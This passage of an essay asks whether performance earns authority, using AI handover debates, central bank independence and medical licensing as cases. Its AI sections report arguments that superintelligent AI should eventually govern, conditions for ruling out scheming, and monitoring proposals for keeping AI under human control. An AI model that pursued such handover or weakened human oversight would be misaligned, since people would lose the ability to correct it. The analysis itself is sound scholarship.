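Bentham's Bulldog replies that if self-government matters morally, an AI that reasons about morality better than people do will know this and leave them whatever control they ought to have. But a kind master can leave a slave control in the same way, so this reply won't persuade anyone who accepts Pettit's first premise.

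A better reply grants that domination is bad and weighs it against other things. Parents whose child would die without the admissions system might reasonably choose the child's life over their own freedom from its power. Bentham's Bulldog takes this much further, arguing that most future minds may be digital and that, if AI would look after their interests better than humans would, billions of beings might benefit for each human who lost a say. No one has established that digital minds would have experiences that matter or that AI would care about them more than people do, and the argument depends on both.

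Even in the hospital, the choice between lives and freedom arises only if patients can't have both. Pettit doesn't object to power that is controlled by the person subject to it. In one of his examples, someone gives a friend the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at a day's notice. He can then refuse her a drink tonight without dominating her, because she set the terms and can end them. The hospital could have kept similar control over its admissions system by continuing to employ a dozen senior staff who could run admissions without it. Pettit's objection is therefore easy to meet where an institution can afford to keep authority revocable, but much harder where competition or cost rules this out.

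### Good decisions that nobody can follow

John Danaher's paper *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) applies this kind of worry to computers. Algocracy is his word for government by algorithm. His argument, slightly simplified, is:

1. Public decision-making is legitimate only if the people it affects can take part in it and understand it to a reasonable degree.
2. Some algorithmic systems work in ways that people can neither take part in nor understand.
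3. So relying on such systems makes public decision-making less legitimate, even when the decisions are good.

Danaher separates secrecy from opacity, and his concern is opacity. A government can order a company to disclose a secret formula, but it can't order anyone to explain a system that no human can follow. He considers several remedies, including human review and closer partnership between people and machines, and doubts that any would fully work.

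One good reply is that people already accept many public decisions they can't follow. Few citizens could check the statistics behind a drug's approval, but most do not feel misgoverned as a result. They may need only a way to contest a decision. The nurse who noticed what was happening to old people did not understand how the system worked. She only needed someone who would look at what happened to the patients and had the power to change the rule.

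Danaher can answer that other experts understand drug trials and can warn the public when something is wrong. If AI systems came to reason in ways that no expert could follow, the public would lose that protection. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears this will happen within five to twenty years. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes his prediction that people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. But an AI system may also prove better than officials at explaining decisions to the public. Institutions would then need a way to tell whether its explanations were true, which is a smaller problem than having no explanations at all.

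### Doing a task and governing people

These questions came up in a public quarrel between AI companies in November 2026. Anthropic makes the AI model Claude, and Dario Amodei is its chief executive. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported for the news site Axios that a consensus had formed among some Anthropic employees. They reportedly thought humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company. She also attributed to "Amodei and others" a view close to Raz's argument, that if AI had clearly proved better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters, it would be irrational, and perhaps wrong, for humans to insist on keeping control.

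Amodei rejected this the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will to AI, and wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". According to Castro, he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, where faster decisions would not justify losing self-government. He also complained that the report had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its reporting.

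A self-driving car does a task for a passenger who chose the destination and could have taken the train. But if a legislature bans human driving because the cars are safer, it governs everyone on the road, including people who love to drive, and has to answer to them for the ban. Mills reports that supporters of handing over control use this example, saying that once the statistics favour self-driving cars, it is logical for people to drive far less, if at all. Accident statistics can show that the car drives better, but whether people should lose the right to drive also depends on how much that right is worth.

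An AI system governs people when it decides what they may do or receive and they have no practical way to refuse or appeal. By this standard, the admissions system was doing a task while it advised doctors, but it had begun to govern patients in a small way by the time it assigned beds at night. Nobody had to decide that it should govern. Amodei's distinction helps us recognize when a system governs, but a company can sincerely oppose AI government while selling systems that gradually begin to govern.

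Mills collected some of Amodei's own remarks, which fall on both sides of the line. Amodei told the *New York Times* that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people will want to turn decisions over to AI, which could mean only letting it drive. He has said that AI systems could one day lead scientific research and give orders to human researchers. In a 2024 essay he described an economy in which AI systems would distribute resources based on what they thought worth rewarding in people. That would be governing, though he offered it as one possibility among others and added that the AI's judgements could come from human values. He has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions, which is close to Raz's exception for matters people should decide for themselves.

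Observers disagree about this record. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, checked Amodei's denial against his earlier public statements and found them consistent. The nearest thing to an exception was a company slide about a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz dates it to 2023 and doubts that the company ever fully approved it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Mills's report could be right about Amodei's staff even if it was unfair to Amodei himself.

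### Whether people have an alternative

In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued against what he called the "silent consensus" that AI will end up running companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good. He published a version of the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus*, noting that the views were his own.

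Ball argues against inevitability by pointing out that believers in the consensus would have predicted far more unemployment by now, given what AI can already do. This is evidence against their timing, but weaker evidence against the outcome they expect. Ball also allowed that if companies run by AI begin to beat those run by people, many basic principles of liberalism "may well have to go out the window". His case for human control depends on this not happening, or on governments preventing it.

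Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects to letting an AI direct civilisation, even a benevolent one that keeps people comfortable. She can't see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. An engineer at a large AI company told her that he would prefer a different outcome to rule by a hopefully kind AI, but that he saw no other once superintelligence arrived, and that it was better than everybody dying. She also quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction, provided people were first convinced that it was fully aligned, meaning that it had the right aims. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that. Her question has some force, because an AI with bad aims could also perform perfectly for years.

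On 30 November OpenAI took a position as a company in *People must remain in control of the future*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. A commentary of the same title by Downes (2026) called the statement a fancy way of saying there are no limits, since the limits are supposed to evolve. Amodei had already accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", by which he meant that they praised human control without changing what they were building. Every company in this argument sells AI that takes over more work each year, so their public statements are weak evidence of what they will do.

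Mowshowitz complains that opponents of handover have no workable plan. He calls handover deeply unwanted, but he thinks every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligent AI, is either worse or too unstable to last. His example is a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, in which people keep control by using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others and keep them below a dangerous level of capability. Mowshowitz praises the proposal but notes that it needs a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak does not know how to set or enforce.

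This is a serious practical problem, but it doesn't show that AI rule would be legitimate. If people can't keep control of superintelligence once it exists, they have a reason to hand over control and a reason not to build it. Mowshowitz's argument favours not building it. It would support handing over control only if somebody were certain to build superintelligence anyway. Companies that say this is certain are partly describing their own plans.

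In June, before the quarrel began, Bentham's Bulldog argued in a personal guest post for the research organisation Forethought that a handover would be good and not merely unavoidable. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that AI could surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed, and that almost all past societies committed terrible wrongs without noticing, as ours probably does too. Advice from AI would not be enough, on this view, because people tend to ignore moral advice they dislike. The essay's conclusion is that AI systems that reflect on ethics and revise their values should eventually make most high-stakes decisions.

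The proposal sets strict conditions. Before any handover, people should have strong evidence that the AI isn't scheming, either from consistent good behaviour when it had important chances to misbehave or from research that identifies its motives directly. The AI should have stable preferences, be skilled at philosophy, be willing to change its mind, and have proved itself in lower-stakes work such as running a company. For a period, people should make the big decisions with its advice. If the handover comes early, there should ideally be a legal process for people to take back control, similar to a constitutional convention.

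The condition about reversal is the weakest part of the plan. A convention would restore people's formal authority, but they could govern only if they still knew how and if the AI systems running everything else cooperated. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that leaving power with humans, who may later pass it to AI, is safer than giving it to AI, which may later pass it back, since humans have also kept bad institutions going for centuries. But people who keep power can still hand it over next year if the evidence improves, whereas people who have given it up may have to rely on the AI's goodwill to get it back. This favours waiting while people are unsure about the AI's aims, although waiting could allow disasters that AI would have prevented.

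### What Anthropic's constitution says

Anthropic's published constitution for Claude describes the character and values the company wants the model to have. In it, Anthropic says it expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in their values and behaviour grows. It considers granting them irrevocable forms of high-stakes power a substantially further step that calls for extreme caution, and it wants to avoid such decisions for now wherever possible.

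Other parts of the constitution also support this view. It requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity, as Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reported when the current version appeared in January. It also tells Claude to give not undermining legitimate human oversight higher priority than its own broader ethical judgement. Training methods are still imprecise, so a model could end up with bad values that nobody intended, and people need to be able to correct it. Yet Anthropic also hopes, in the same document, that Claude will eventually be good by the standard of a true, universal ethics, if there is one, and Bentham's Bulldog quotes that passage with approval. The two aims are compatible as long as nobody can verify that a model has met that standard. If somebody could, Anthropic would face Raz's argument in its strongest form, and the constitution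 leaves open how to answer it.

Its caution also concerns power that people knowingly grant, and the hospital's board never knowingly granted its admissions system anything irrevocable.

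## Central banks and the authority earned by low inflation

A central bank, such as the Federal Reserve (the Fed) in the United States, steers the interest rate banks charge each other for overnight loans, which affects what everyone else pays to borrow. Low rates encourage spending and hiring, but if the bank keeps them low for too long, prices rise faster. The governments of most rich countries have promised not to interfere in these decisions. If experts gain authority by performing well, we would expect central banks to have earned that promise by keeping inflation low.

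### Why a government would tie its own hands

The standard case for insulating central banks rests on distrust of governments, and it would hold even if the bankers had no track record. If a government promises low inflation, and firms and unions believe it when they agree next year's wages, the government can then cut interest rates and let prices rise faster than they expected. Because wages are already fixed, hiring becomes cheaper and unemployment falls for a while. The temptation to do this is strongest before an election, but Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that even a government that cared only about its citizens' interests would face it. Firms and unions know about this temptation, so they don't believe the promise.

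Barro and Gordon (1983) developed this into a model of inflation. Suppose, for example, that the government gains 4 points for each percentage point of inflation above what people expected, because of the extra jobs, and loses π²/2 points when inflation is π per cent. At the margin, more inflation adds 4 points and subtracts π, so the government chooses 4% whatever people expect.

| People expect | Government delivers | Value of the surprise | Cost of inflation | Total |
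|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0% | 4% | +16 | −8 | +8 |
| 4% | 4% | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| 4% | 0% | −16 | 0 | −16 |

If people expected no inflation, the government would gain 8 points by surprising them with inflation. People foresee this and expect 4%, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs and loses 8 points. If the government then delivered zero inflation, it would cause a recession and lose 16 points.

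Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed giving the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does. A central banker who valued the extra jobs at 2 instead of 4 would choose 2% inflation, and the country would lose 2 points instead of 8. One who gave the jobs no value would choose zero inflation. Rogoff advised against appointing such a banker, because they would also ignore unemployment after a shock such as a jump in oil prices. The arrangement fails if the government can dismiss the banker whenever it wants a boom, because people would then expect 4% inflation again.

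Politicians acted on this idea long before economists modelled it. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a ruling on the president's power to fire Fed officials, Chief Justice John Roberts traced it to the Revolutionary War. Congress had printed so much money that the currency was almost worthless, so it created a bank whose directors answered only to private stockholders. Congress trusted this bank before it had any record. Alexander Hamilton later cited the bank's wartime service when he argued for a successor, the First Bank of the United States. He wanted it to have private directors too, because mere suspicion of political meddling "would continually corrode the vitals of the credit of the Bank".

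Politicians also took this authority back, though the economy suffered when they did. Congress let the First Bank's charter expire in 1811, then chartered a Second Bank in 1816 after severe financial instability following the War of 1812. President Andrew Jackson vetoed an extension of that charter in 1832, and the country then had no central bank until 1913, a period that included a series of ruinous panics.

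### Volcker's results and Greenspan's standing

The Fed's governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". This protection did not prevent the inflation of the 1970s. Richard Nixon pressed the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, for easier money before the 1972 election, as White House recordings show. Economists disagree about how much of the later inflation came from Burns's compliance rather than from oil prices and mistaken theories. By the spring of 1980 consumer prices were more than 14% higher than a year earlier.

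Paul Volcker became chair in August 1979 and set out to end high inflation. The Fed's main interest rate reached about 19% in 1981, and unemployment reached 10.8% at the end of 1982, then the highest since the Second World War. Builders mailed pieces of timber to the Fed in protest, and farmers surrounded its headquarters with tractors. Inflation fell below 4%, and President Ronald Reagan reappointed Volcker in 1983. Volcker had much the same legal protection as Burns, but his success made politicians think they ought to interfere less with the Fed.

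Alan Greenspan, who succeeded Paul Volcker in 1987 and stayed until 2006, got most of the benefit. Inflation averaged about 3%, and the country had only two recessions, both short. Economists still argue over how much of this calm came from good policy and how much from cheap imports, new technology and luck. Politicians mostly gave Greenspan the credit, and presidents of both parties reappointed him. While running for president, Senator John McCain joked that if Greenspan died, he would prop him up in dark glasses and keep him in the job.

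Members of Congress began to want Greenspan's opinion on matters the Fed did not decide. In January 2001 he told the Senate Budget Committee that large expected budget surpluses left room for tax cuts. Supporters of President George W. Bush's tax cuts treated his testimony as an endorsement. Greenspan had also suggested a mechanism to limit the cuts if the surpluses failed to appear, but Congress passed the cuts without it.

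### The dispute over derivatives

Greenspan's influence mattered more in a dispute over derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower repays a loan. Banks traded enormous numbers of them privately, and regulators could see little of this trading. In May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, under its chair Brooksley Born, published a paper in which it asked whether these private contracts needed more rules. Greenspan, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin and Arthur Levitt, who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, objected publicly the same day. In July Greenspan told Congress that deals professionals had negotiated privately did not need to be regulated.

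Two months later the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which held huge derivative positions, came close to collapse, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged for the fund's creditors to rescue it. Congress nevertheless barred Born's commission for six months from making new rules. In December 2000 it exempted most of these contracts from the commission's control.

Greenspan had no formal authority over the commission. His influence came from his reputation as the country's best judge of economic risk, which was based largely on the economy's performance under his interest rates. That record was poor evidence of his judgment about derivatives. If he had set rates badly, inflation or unemployment would probably have exposed the mistake within a few years. But a long boom barely tested his belief that self-interest would lead lenders to protect themselves from reckless deals.

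On 23 October 2008, during the financial crisis, Greenspan told a House committee that he had found "a flaw" in his model of how the world works, and that lenders' failure to protect their own shareholders had left him in "shocked disbelief". He said that for forty years or more he had seen "very considerable evidence that it was working exceptionally well". He accepted that credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default, had serious problems, but he still defended most other derivatives. A majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded in 2011 that privately traded derivatives had contributed significantly to the crisis, though its Republican members dissented. Greenspan had left office almost three years before he testified, so Congress could hear him explain his mistake but could no longer impose any consequence on him.

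It is hard to say how much Greenspan's reputation affected the outcome, because Rubin and Levitt took the same side, and so did the banks, which lobbied hard. In 2004 he warned Congress that the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had grown dangerously large and asked it to limit them. The companies had powerful allies in both parties, and Congress passed no major reform until the summer of 2008, weeks before the government had to take them over. Greenspan's record gave politicians a respectable reason to defer to him, but this episode and the missing limit on the tax cuts suggest that they did so most readily when he recommended what they or their supporters already wanted.

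### Whether insulated banks performed better

If central banks earned their insulation through performance, they should have helped to produce low inflation, and governments should have insulated them because of it. Economists have much more often studied the related question of whether insulated banks deliver lower inflation.

The best-known study, Alesina and Summers's *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), compared 16 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Countries whose politicians controlled the central bank tended to have higher and more variable inflation, but political control had little visible effect on growth or unemployment. In the textbook version of their chart, Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*, Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, averaged about 3% inflation from 1955 to 1988, while New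 Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent, averaged about 8%.

A chart of 16 countries can't separate the effect of central bank independence from other differences between countries such as Germany and Spain. Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, tried to do so using data from 62 countries on inflation from 1973 to 1994. They first compared independence and inflation without adjusting for other differences. Among 18 high-income countries, each one-standard-deviation increase in legal independence was associated with inflation about 1.2 percentage points lower. Among the rest, countries with more independent banks had higher inflation, though this could easily have been chance.

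They then allowed for other differences between countries, including openness to trade, political instability, government debt and inflation between 1948 and 1972. In rich countries, the estimated benefit of independence fell by more than half, to about 0.6 points, and was no longer statistically significant. Rich countries with one point more inflation in the earlier period had about 1.8 points more in the later one, which suggests that lasting features of a country affect its inflation whatever its central bank law.

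The estimate for rich countries is imprecise because it uses nine explanatory variables for only 18 countries. It is compatible with anything from a reduction of about two points to an increase of about one, a range that includes the original figure of 1.2. Campillo and Miron therefore showed that the simple comparison was unreliable, but not that independence has no effect.

Measuring independence is also difficult. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* lists several objections, including that researchers turn legal wording into numbers in questionable ways and that they may find only the immediate cause of low inflation. If voters hate inflation, they may get both an independent central bank and low inflation, and the statute could then do little more than reflect their preference.

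Later researchers followed countries before and after they changed the law. In *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) found that reform was associated with lower inflation mainly where politicians faced moderate constraints. Inflation was usually low already where constraints were strong, and rulers could often ignore the new law where they were weak. Zimbabwe, for example, made its central bank more independent in 1995 and later had one of the worst inflations in history. The difference between moderately and weakly constrained countries is less certain, because the researchers generally couldn't rule out that reform worked equally well in both.

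They also found some evidence of what they call a seesaw effect, in which politicians who lose one tool turn to another. Colombia made its central bank independent in 1991, and inflation fell. President Ernesto Samper later faced a scandal over drug money in his campaign and, according to several commentators, bought support with public spending, including large pay rises for teachers. In the 1970s, another Colombian government in political trouble had paid for similar favours partly by creating money.

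More recent work is more favourable to central bank independence. Romelli (2025), in a working paper for the European Central Bank (ECB), studied 155 countries between 1972 and 2023 and found that reforms made monetary policy more disciplined, with larger reforms taking ten years to reach their full effect. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025), in *Long Run Inflation*, found that reforms lowered inflation much more in the long run than in the short run and, unlike most earlier researchers, that the long-run effect was larger in developing countries. SUERF's *Long run inflation central bank independence matters*, a summary of that study, explains that inflation is persistent, so a small early change can build up over many years. A study that compares averages or measures effects only a year or two ahead could miss this.

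The estimated effects are not always large. According to Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026), an ECB blog post reported that a reform of average size raised credibility by 6% after ten years. Credibility there meant how close inflation came to the official target, so it measured results rather than public trust. The ECB also has an obvious interest in finding that independence works. Independence probably helps to keep inflation low where a government has to obey its own laws, but the original chart made the benefit look larger and more certain than it is.

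### Whether low inflation earned the insulation

The order of events fits poorly with the idea that central banks earned their independence by keeping inflation low. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that in several countries, including Argentina, inflation began to fall before the bank became independent. Usually, a government had already decided to fight inflation and made the bank independent as part of the same set of reforms. In Britain, inflation had been low for several years when the government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1997. But a politician, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, had been setting the rates, so those results did not prove that the Bank would decide well alone.

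The economist Adam Posen offered another explanation in the 1990s. He argued that banks and other lenders dislike inflation because it erodes the value of what borrowers owe them, and that central bank independence survives only where lenders have enough political power to defend it. Campillo and Miron report that his index of the financial sector's opposition to inflation predicted both central bank independence and low inflation, and that independence no longer predicted inflation once he controlled for that opposition. But in their own, broader study, financial opposition explained little of the difference in inflation between countries, which makes Posen's argument less convincing about what causes inflation than about who protects a central bank.

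The political scientist Kathleen McNamara argued in *Rational Fictions* (2002) that governments copied one another. Respectable modern countries were expected to have an independent central bank, so governments with very different economies adopted one to reassure investors and other governments. Governments often faced outside pressure too. Members of the European Union had to make their central banks independent to join the euro, and the International Monetary Fund sent a mission to advise Zimbabwe on its central bank law in the year the country changed it.

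Performance still mattered when governments imitated one another, since they were partly copying Germany's success. The German central bank had kept inflation low for decades, and its record helped to win political independence for central banks in other countries that had no such record. Congress's mistake in deferring to Greenspan on derivatives was to trust the same man on a new subject, whereas the mistake here was to trust a different institution with the same task, in a country with different courts, politicians and unions. A hospital that buys an AI system because it worked well in another hospital takes a similar risk.

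The history therefore only partly supports the claim that good performance earns authority. Good results made politicians respect Volcker and Greenspan more, and helped Greenspan influence decisions outside his job. But central banks' legal independence had several causes, and a bank's own record was seldom the main one.

### What high inflation did to trust

Inflation returned in 2021 as economies reopened after the pandemic and supplies ran short. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 then pushed energy prices higher. Many central bankers had expected the rise in inflation to pass quickly. When the Fed first raised rates in March 2022, US prices were already rising by about 8% a year. Inflation peaked at 9.1% in the United States, 10.6% in the euro area and 11.1% in Britain.

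Public confidence fell sharply. Gallup asks Americans whether they trust the Fed's chair to do or recommend the right thing for the economy. The share with at least a fair amount of confidence in Jerome Powell, who led the Fed from 2018 to 2026, fell from 55% in 2021 to 43% in 2022 and 36% in 2023, the lowest Gallup had recorded for any chair. Greenspan had scored around 70% in the early 2000s. The Bank of England regularly asks the British public whether it is doing its job well. The share satisfied minus the share dissatisfied turned negative in 2022 and reached −21 percentage points in August 2023, the lowest since the survey began in 1999.

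Some of this reflected low confidence in leaders generally. In the same 2023 Gallup poll, President Joe Biden scored 35%, and the leaders of both parties in Congress scored below 40%. Americans also continued to expect inflation of only about 3% a year over the following five to ten years, according to the University of Michigan's survey of consumers. They had lost confidence in Powell but still expected inflation to fall, and by mid-2023 it was down to 3%.

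Trust in central bankers can therefore fall quickly when they do badly, which should reassure anyone worried about unchecked authority. But inflation is unusually easy for the public to notice, because people see it whenever they buy food, whereas few people noticed the risks in derivatives before 2008. Central banks' legal powers also change much more slowly than public opinion after a failure. Eijffinger and de Haan, in *Central bank independence*, report that reforms after 2016 increased independence in 35 cases and reduced it in only 7, even though many people blamed central banks for failing to prevent the 2008 crisis.

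### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

President Donald Trump, who wants lower interest rates, has put more direct pressure on the Fed's independence than any president in decades. In August 2025 he tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor whose term runs until 2038, after a housing official accused her of mortgage fraud. The alleged fraud dates from 2021, before she joined the Fed, and she denies it. No president had tried to fire a Fed governor before. Cook sued, and the lower courts let her stay in office while the case proceeded.

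Powell also came under pressure, over an accusation that he had misled Congress. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of him in January 2026 and later dropped it, according to Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed’s Cook*. Powell and Cook both denied wrongdoing and accused Trump of trying to take control of the bank to carry out his policy goals, according to the ABA Journal.

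On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cook by five votes to four. The government had argued that no court could review the president's decision that he had cause to fire her. The majority disagreed, because governors would have to consider the risk of removal whenever they voted if any past misstep could serve as a pretext. It set "a substantial threshold" for cause, which depends on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it relates to the job. But it decided the case on the narrower ground that Trump had not given Cook proper notice of the evidence or a chance to answer it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) stresses that the justices left open whether Trump could still remove her for cause.

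Trump tried again in October, setting up a committee of inquiry to question Cook at the White House, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). Its three members are his chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, his choice for labour secretary, Keith Sonderling, and Andrea Lucas, whom he appointed to lead the federal agency on job discrimination. On 17 November Cook refused to take part. Her lawyer called the panel "a façade designed to obscure a predetermined decision", according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The administration has threatened to go ahead without her and to hold her absence against her. The hearing is due on 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’* (2026). As of early December 2026, she is still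 a governor.

Trump began attacking Powell, whom he had appointed, in 2018, when inflation was close to the Fed's 2% target. His complaint then, as now, was that interest rates were too high, and the timing doesn't suggest that he was punishing the Fed for the inflation of 2021 to 2023. Low public confidence may have made the Fed easier to attack, but its good performance hadn't protected it in 2018.

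The danger is political capture, in which a politician gains real authority over a decision that the law gives to someone else. In Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021. The bank then cut rates while prices were rising fast, and official inflation reached 85% in October 2022. In the small model, a banker who fears dismissal chooses the government's 4%. A president doesn't need to fire many governors, because the others can see what happened to the first one.

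The power to remove an expert is one of the strongest checks on that expert, which makes it dangerous when held by someone who wants to control the expert's decisions. The supplier's power to update the hospital's admissions system carries the same danger. For the Fed, the Supreme Court let the president remove a governor but required him to give reasons that a court can examine. This protects against capture only if the court is independent and can act before the damage is done.

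The Fed's protection now depends on an exception. On the day it ruled for Cook, the Court also held that presidents may fire the heads of most other independent agencies at will, according to PBS News' *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now* (2026). The majority justified the exception mainly by the history of the early national banks, but it also declined to "sow doubt" about one of the world's most important financial institutions. Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected in dissent that the two rulings were in serious tension and that the question deserved more than a few paragraphs. The majority's worry resembles the hospital board's, since an institution that many people depend on becomes risky to disturb, whether or not its protection is justified. But Congress can still change the Fed's protection by passing a law. Kevin Warsh, Powell's successor, acknowledged this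 in July when a congresswoman asked whether he worked for Trump and he replied, "Our independence came from you," according to Prokerala's *I'd continue to do my job* (2026).

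## Doctors and the authority earned by medical progress

Unlike central bank independence, which protects a few people the legislature can name, medical authority belongs to a whole profession, whose members make decisions about one patient at a time and mostly in private. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, doctors in the United States and Britain persuaded governments to let them decide, largely among themselves, who could train, who could practise and who should lose the right to. They gained much of this authority before most cures existed. Medicine later became enormously better at keeping people alive, which makes doctors seem a clearer example of experts earning authority by performing well than they are.

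### What doctors control

The sociologist Eliot Freidson, in *Profession of Medicine* (1970), argued that a profession differs from other skilled work because its members decide for themselves what counts as doing it well. They defend this by claiming that outsiders know too little to judge them, that they work conscientiously without supervision, and that they will deal with the few colleagues who don't. Wolinsky's *The Professional Dominance Perspective Revisited* (1988) quotes Freidson as writing that this special status rests on a "persuasive profession of the extraordinary trustworthiness of its members".

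If patients can't tell good treatment from bad, they can't easily tell whether the profession disciplines bad doctors either. Freidson studied how doctors in a group practice handled colleagues they thought careless. Usually they spoke to the colleague privately, and if that failed, they stopped referring patients to him. This protected their own patients, but the colleague went on treating others. Wolinsky argued that the profession's neglect of its promise to regulate itself might threaten its autonomy more than any outside force.

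Doctors also gained control over other people's work. *The Changing Character of the Medical Profession* describes Freidson's view that many occupations run their own work without having much power, and that doctors became dominant partly by directing others. The nurses and technicians who take a doctor's orders are often the first to see the doctor's mistakes, but they may risk their jobs by reporting them.

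### Authority before cures

American doctors had to win legal protection twice, because most states repealed their early licensing laws or stopped enforcing them in the 1830s and 1840s. Many voters saw the laws as a privilege for men whose bleeding and purging worked no better than their rivals' herbs. The sociologist Paul Starr, in *The Social Transformation of American Medicine* (1982), says the profession consolidated its authority between 1850 and 1930. The main steps in that process compare with the arrival of effective treatments as follows.

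| Period | Steps towards self-regulation | New treatments that worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1840s and 1850s | Doctors found the American Medical Association (1847); Britain creates the General Medical Council (1858) | Ether as an anaesthetic (1846) |
| 1860s to 1880s | American states bring back licensing, and the Supreme Court upholds it (1889) | Antiseptic surgery (1867) |
| 1890s and 1900s | The American Medical Association sets up a council on education (1904) | Diphtheria antitoxin (1890s) |
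| 1910s and 1920s | The Flexner report (1910) speeds the closure of weak medical schools | The first effective syphilis drug (1910); insulin (1922) |
| 1930s and 1940s | Boards that certify specialists spread | Sulfa drugs (1930s); penicillin (1940s) |

By 1910 a good surgeon could remove an appendix fairly safely, and a good physician could prevent smallpox and treat diphtheria. Neither could do much about pneumonia, tuberculosis or most other infections. Licensing laws nevertheless gave doctors authority over all of medicine, including the large part where they could do little to help. The profession won control of its own membership a generation before it had drugs that reliably cured common bacterial infections.

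Abraham Flexner, a schoolteacher whom the Carnegie Foundation hired to inspect medical schools, wrote the 1910 report. He visited 155 schools in 18 months and measured them against Johns Hopkins, according to *Demolishing the Myth of the Default Human That Is Killing Black Mothers*. Many were small businesses that depended on fees and admitted almost anyone. The number of medical schools in the United States was already falling, from about 160 in 1906 to about 130 in 1910, as licensing boards asked for longer and more expensive training. In January 1914, a medical journal's column, *Our Contemporaries*, counted about 95 full-time schools "not destined to speedy extinction".

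Flexner judged medical schools by their laboratories, teachers and entry requirements. He had no figures on whether their graduates' patients did better, so his report set a standard for training without measuring performance. The standard was hardest on schools with little money. Of fourteen medical schools founded to train Black doctors, only Howard and Meharry survived. Flexner had recommended keeping those two, though *Projected Estimates of African American Medical Graduates* notes that the others also suffered from poor funding and segregation. Black patients, who relied on these schools for doctors, had almost no say in this.

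### The lobbying explanation

The economist Milton Friedman argued that medical licensing works much as a medieval guild did, by limiting the number of doctors and so raising their incomes. There is good evidence that doctors organised to serve their own interests. In the late nineteenth century, mainstream doctors often allied with homeopaths, whom they regarded as quacks, to get licensing laws through state legislatures. Laws that simply rewarded competence would have excluded the homeopaths. Membership of the American Medical Association (AMA) then grew from about 8,000 in 1900 to about 70,000 in 1910, or half the country's doctors.

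The AMA was also partly responsible for Flexner's survey, which looked independent. Its education council asked the Carnegie Foundation for the survey in 1908 to promote the council's own plans for reform, according to *Medical specialty certification in the United States*, which describes professions as acting from a "dual motive" of service and economic gain. *Lessons learned*, a history of veterinary training, recounts that the council's secretary, Nathan Colwell, inspected schools alongside Flexner.

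Lobbying can't be the whole explanation, because the AMA lobbied for decades after 1847 and achieved little. It succeeded once laboratory science had given doctors some striking results and a great deal of prestige. Doctors' interests also overlapped with those of patients, since closing a school that taught no anatomy raised existing doctors' incomes and protected the public from its poorly trained graduates.

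Performance mattered more once doctors already had their authority. By the 1950s antibiotics and safer surgery had made them heroes, and few politicians wanted to interfere. A reviewer of Starr's book in The New York Review of Books wrote that American medicine had enjoyed "a sovereignty unmatched by that of any other field". That authority extended beyond treatment. In 1949 the AMA spent about $1.5 million fighting President Harry Truman's plan for national health insurance, in what was then the most expensive lobbying campaign the country had seen. Doctors had learned nothing from penicillin about who should pay for care, but its success gave their opinion on the subject more weight, as low inflation did for Greenspan's opinion on derivatives.

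### Lobotomy and the wrong measure

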